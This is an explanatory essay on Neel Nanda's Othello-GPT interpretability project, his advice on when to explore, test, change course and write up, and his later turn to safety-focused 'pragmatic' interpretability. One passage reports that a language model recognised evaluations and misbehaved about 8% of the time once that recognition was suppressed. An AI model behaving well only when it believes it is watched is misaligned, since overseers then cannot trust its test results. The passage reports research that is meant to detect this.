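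Researchers also disagree about what should count as a world model. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite experiments by Vafa and co-authors on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. This version did not treat identical boards reached by different openings as the same, and it produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The version Nanda studied, which was trained on random games, did not have this problem. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg prefer to define a world model by a network's internals rather than its behaviour, since a lookup table could play tic-tac-toe perfectly without representing the game in any interesting sense. By that definition, behavioural failures alone are not enough to tell whether a network has a world model.

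The random-games network isn't perfect either. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58, although its top choice is almost always legal. A linear probe can also detect from the network's activations whether the move just played was legal. Cao and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether editing the activations along the probe's direction would make the network make illegal moves.

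## When should a researcher explore, test, change course or write up?

Nanda was a beginner at Othello but experienced with transformers. In the 2023 post he says this experience helped him think of hypotheses, choose techniques and judge which results mattered. He mentions in particular his sense of which algorithms a transformer can carry out easily. That probably explains how he could see from a one-line note about turns why linear probes for colour had failed.

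### What made 20 hours enough

Nanda learned Othello by playing against a computer for 30 to 60 minutes. He found that players often capture diagonally, that a distant move can flip a disc, and that he could mostly ignore passes. The neuron L5N1393 responds to a diagonal capture, which is easier to recognise after a few games. Nanda admits that he got carried away because it was fun and could have managed with less.

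Good tools also saved time. Exploration consists of many small experiments, each prompted by the last, so a delay between having an idea and seeing the result slows the whole project. Nanda had written TransformerLens to shorten that delay. He ran the network on 100 games and stored the activations, so he could answer many questions without running it again. He also wrote functions to draw the logits on a picture of the board and to turn a list of moves into a position.

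The task also helped. A short program can compute the true board after every move, so probe labels are easy to generate and wrong guesses are quick to detect. Nobody can similarly specify what a language model should represent after reading a paragraph. Nanda recommended such algorithmic problems for this reason, but he called them a double-edged sword because they are less interesting and less like real models. He admitted that choosing them was partly a way of gaming his own measure, research insight per hour.

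He also lost time by spending about four hours making attractive plots and fixing bugs in animations, and by loading all 4.5 million games when 10,000 would have been more than enough. In hindsight, he would have left some of this preparation until he knew what he needed. Once the probe worked, he was tempted to keep inspecting more neurons and attention patterns. He advises researchers to notice when they have stopped learning and move on.

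That is hard to do in the moment, because a useful detour and a waste of time can look alike. Nanda says he got sidetracked when he browsed neurons with no particular goal. But the browsing helped convince him that this network's neurons were interpretable, and he then concentrated on L5N1393. He gives no test in the 2023 post for telling the two apart, and much of what he has since said about research method is about this problem.

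### Three modes and four stages

Later in 2023, Nanda told The Inside View that he works in three ways. When he has a guess about what is going on, he repeatedly checks predictions that should hold if the guess is right. When things are going so well that he suspects wishful thinking, he tries to prove himself wrong. When he is too confused to do either, he tries to get more familiar with the problem by plotting things and following his curiosity. He said this last approach had led to his biggest insights.

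The interviewer objected that Nanda had elsewhere stressed being open to surprise, which seemed to conflict with starting from hypotheses. Nanda replied that researchers need both, because it is hard to notice a surprise if you have no expectations. He recommended having more than one hypothesis, perhaps two, and assuming that both are probably wrong. In the Othello work, for example, the swapped colours on D1 and E2 stood out because he was describing the board in black and white, and that description kept failing.

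In April 2025, after supervising more than 20 papers, Nanda (2025) set out a fuller scheme with four stages of research in *How I Think About My Research Process*. The table combines that scheme with related advice he published the same year.

| Stage | Aim | A question to ask | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Choose a problem | Would I be surprised if a month's work turned up nothing interesting? | You have a problem, perhaps from a mentor |
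| Exploration | Gain information | Am I learning enough for the time I spend? | You have a specific hypothesis and some idea of what evidence would test it |
| Understanding | Convince yourself that the hypothesis is true or false | What am I learning, and is it relevant? | You are fairly convinced either way |
| Distillation | Turn the findings into a few clear, well-supported claims | What could I be missing? | You publish, or a gap sends you back |

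Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring. They expect to have a hypothesis and an obvious next step, and feel they are failing when they have neither. In his experience, working out what is happening and what to do about it often takes more than half of a project. Most of the 2023 narrative describes this exploration stage.

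By September 2025 he was also giving time limits. For a short practice project, he suggests changing approach after two hours without learning anything, and changing problem after two or three dead ends. For longer projects, the limits are five hours for an approach and two days for the overall direction. He also advises trying to think of a faster way to learn the same thing before running any experiment that will take more than 30 minutes.

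These limits are rules of thumb from his own research and from supervising others, and he has no data comparing them with other limits. He also warns that some people need the opposite advice. A researcher who changes direction too often never explores anything properly, while one who struggles to drop an idea can waste weeks on it.

### Did he train the probe too early?

In 2025 Nanda warned researchers not to stop exploring as soon as they have a plausible hypothesis. They should first look for results it doesn't explain and consider other explanations. He wrote that they should normally place most of their belief in "something I haven't thought of yet". Yet in 2023 he went straight to training a probe because one neuron and a few others seemed to fit his idea.

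The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the danger Nanda describes is becoming attached to an idea and missing the real explanation, and researchers can run a quick test without becoming attached. He also wrote in 2025 that too much scepticism can stop people from following up promising ideas. In his view, believing something false for a while does little harm during exploration, provided researchers move fast and keep trying to disprove it.

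Whether a cheap test really escapes the warning depends on how much each possible result would reveal. Nanda finds it useful to think about evidence in terms of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after a successful test:

P(H | success) = P(H) · P(success | H) / [P(H) · P(success | H) + P(not H) · P(success | not H)]

Suppose, for illustration, that he had given the mine/theirs idea a 30% chance of being right. Because he had guessed the layer and the training settings, also suppose that the probe had only a 50% chance of working even if the idea was right, and a 2% chance if it was wrong. Success would then raise his confidence to 91%, but failure would lower it only to 18%.

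On those assumptions the probe was well worth training, though it could quickly show only that the direction was promising, not that it was doomed. In his 2025 advice, Nanda stresses failing fast, which means asking how you could find out as soon as possible that a direction is doomed.

The warning applies more clearly to Nanda's incomplete explanation of neuron L5N1393. The incompleteness mattered little because he took only a broader idea from the neuron and then tested that idea separately. If he had published an account of the neuron itself, he would have needed to explore for longer.

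### Stricter rules for testing

Nanda demands much stronger evidence once a project moves from exploration to understanding. While exploring, he is happy to study a single example in depth. When testing a hypothesis, he wants measurements across many cases, and he wants any individual examples to be randomly sampled because it is easy to pick favourable ones unintentionally. He makes an exception for claims that something exists, which one good example can establish. By these standards, the 30 strongest activations of L5N1393 were useful for suggesting a hypothesis but poor evidence for it.

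He also insists on baselines, meaning simpler methods that a new one has to beat. Someone who steers a language model by editing its activations should check whether changing the model's instructions works just as well, and should put as much effort into tuning the baseline as into the new method. Nanda gives the example of RMU, a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Its inventors thought it relied on a meaningful direction in the activations, but later researchers found that a random direction worked equally well, because the method was adding a vector large enough to break the model.

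To find rival explanations, Nanda suggests spending five minutes listing ways the hypothesis could be false, then designing experiments to test them. He recommends recording which claims came before the results and which came after, since a successful prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation devised afterwards. He is particularly suspicious of exciting results, because most true results are dull and a fair number of false ones are exciting. He estimates, from impression only, that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers weren't sceptical enough, and he now thinks working quickly is little excuse for that.

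### When to start writing

For Nanda, distillation begins when a researcher is fairly convinced of the answer. Other people need more convincing because they haven't seen the small pieces of evidence that built up along the way. He suggests reducing the work to one to three claims, building a rigorous case for each, and stating the limitations openly. He would rather read a careful negative result than a poorly supported positive one.

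Nanda thinks people usually start writing up too late. He tells the researchers he supervises to begin about a month before a conference deadline. While writing a first draft, they often notice missing experiments and sometimes realize that they hadn't understood their own project. Starting early leaves them time to run more experiments.

However, researchers who think about publication from the very beginning may choose questions because they will look good, or collect evidence that reviewers like instead of evidence that would settle the question. Nanda thinks the form of a write-up matters much less than the evidence, and that a blog post can be enough.

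### Speed as a way of learning

In 2023 Nanda had no idea whether newcomers should copy his pace. By 2025 he was recommending short projects to them, but mainly as practice. He advises spending no more than a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, with at least an hour after each to review what went wrong. He then recommends sprints of one or two weeks, switching projects after each sprint unless the current one is going very well. Using short projects as practice removes much of the risk he had worried about, since a mistaken conclusion in a throwaway project misleads nobody else.

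Nanda tells beginners not to worry at first about having original ideas, because that skill can take months to develop. They can extend a published paper or take a problem from a mentor. He once wrote a blog post every day for a month to overcome his perfectionism, according to Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with him. He also had to suppress that perfectionism during the Othello project.

Nanda told Wiblin that anyone entering a field without using language models was making a mistake. He said the models were bad at matching experts but good at junior-level work. He recommends asking a model to set exercises on a paper instead of just summarising it, and to criticise a draft as if someone else had written it, since models tend to flatter the user. For research code, he advises rewriting the key experiments by hand if a model produced most of the original. He expected his advice on particular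 tools to become outdated quickly.

Language models can now do much of the plotting and routine coding that took up Nanda's time in 2023. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports that AI agents were already running interpretability experiments when told to, and that the bottleneck had moved to reviewing and trusting their work. Nanda's rules for the understanding stage are more important now because researchers can produce unchecked results much faster.

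### Another Othello sprint

Nanda uses research sprints to choose whom to mentor. He asks applicants to MATS, a research training programme, to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem, with a maximum of 20, and allows up to two more hours for a summary (*Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, 2025). In 2025, Alfred Wong used an application to Nanda's MATS group as a deadline for a 16-hour Othello project, his first attempt at this kind of research.

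Wong had already trained a transformer on a six-by-six version of Othello and used it to replicate the main findings of Li's group and Nanda. He then tried to work out how the network computes the whole board. He trained many probes that were not very useful, his code became messy, and he felt bogged down. For the sprint he chose a much narrower question, how the network computes which squares are empty.

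He measured how much of each attention head's output lay along the probe directions for empty squares. One head in layer 2 stood out, and the direction for a single square, D5, accounted for over half of its output. The head attended to the move D5 if it had already been played, and otherwise to the first move. Wong hypothesized that the head records whether D5 is empty.

When the 16 hours were up, his plots of the head's weights were still too confusing to confirm this, partly because he had taken two shortcuts. He had obtained a direction for the latest move by subtracting one probe from another, and he had assumed that the network's original code for a move's place in the game was still meaningful by layer 2. He checked that assumption and found it was false. After he trained new probes for both properties, the weights showed the pattern he expected.

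Wong's narrow question and fixed deadline got him to drop a tangent, but he needed the follow-up work to reach a convincing result. He hadn't yet switched the head off to see whether the network needed it, and he couldn't explain why a head in layer 2 would recompute information already available after the layer 0 attention heads. He read the literature only after the sprint, found an existing method for discovering features automatically, and concluded that reading first would have made more sense.

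### From board games to safety

Nanda has since withdrawn his advice to pick algorithmic problems. In September 2025 he listed interpreting toy models trained on such tasks, including some of his own earlier work, among the field's past fads. He wrote that researchers already know these models are sometimes interpretable, and he doubted that more detailed findings would carry over to real models. He had already told The Inside View in 2023 that people too often build elegant theories on toy models without checking them in real language models.

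*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained his Google DeepMind team's new approach that December. It recommends choosing a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then finding a "proxy task", something researchers can measure today that tracks progress towards that goal. One example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests but had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

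The team drew the lesson partly from its own mistakes. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which try to split a network's activations into interpretable features, and at first judged them by how accurately they reconstructed the activations. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he had learned little from the first half of that year. The team made progress when it tried the technique on actual tasks. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simple tools such as linear probes did better when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

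Nanda still leaves room for curiosity. His team starts in a setting that seems promising, explores freely for about two weeks, then looks for an objective task to check whether it has found anything true and useful. The Othello project nearly fits this pattern. It was short and ended by testing whether edits would change the network's legal moves, but it had no direct link to a safety problem.

A proxy task can replace only part of what Othello provided. In Othello, Nanda could check what the network represented. Success on a proxy task shows that a method works, but the explanation of why it works may still be wrong, as happened with RMU.

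A commenter on the post by Nanda, Engels and colleagues objected to the new approach, arguing that open-ended curiosity drives many important discoveries and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest steps. Nanda's 2023 result gives some support to the argument for curiosity, but he was working on a question the field already considered important, and he risked only a few days on it.

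Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as Nanda. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted over the past year from trying to understand networks fully towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Nanda also remains cautious about assuming that neurons in language models are as easy to read as Othello-GPT's. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons are readable, after examining the language model Qwen3-32B. Nanda objected that Cammarata was stretching the meaning of "readable" too far. If Nanda is right, a researcher who starts with individual neurons in a language model should expect slower progress than Nanda made with neuron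 L5N1393 in Othello-GPT.
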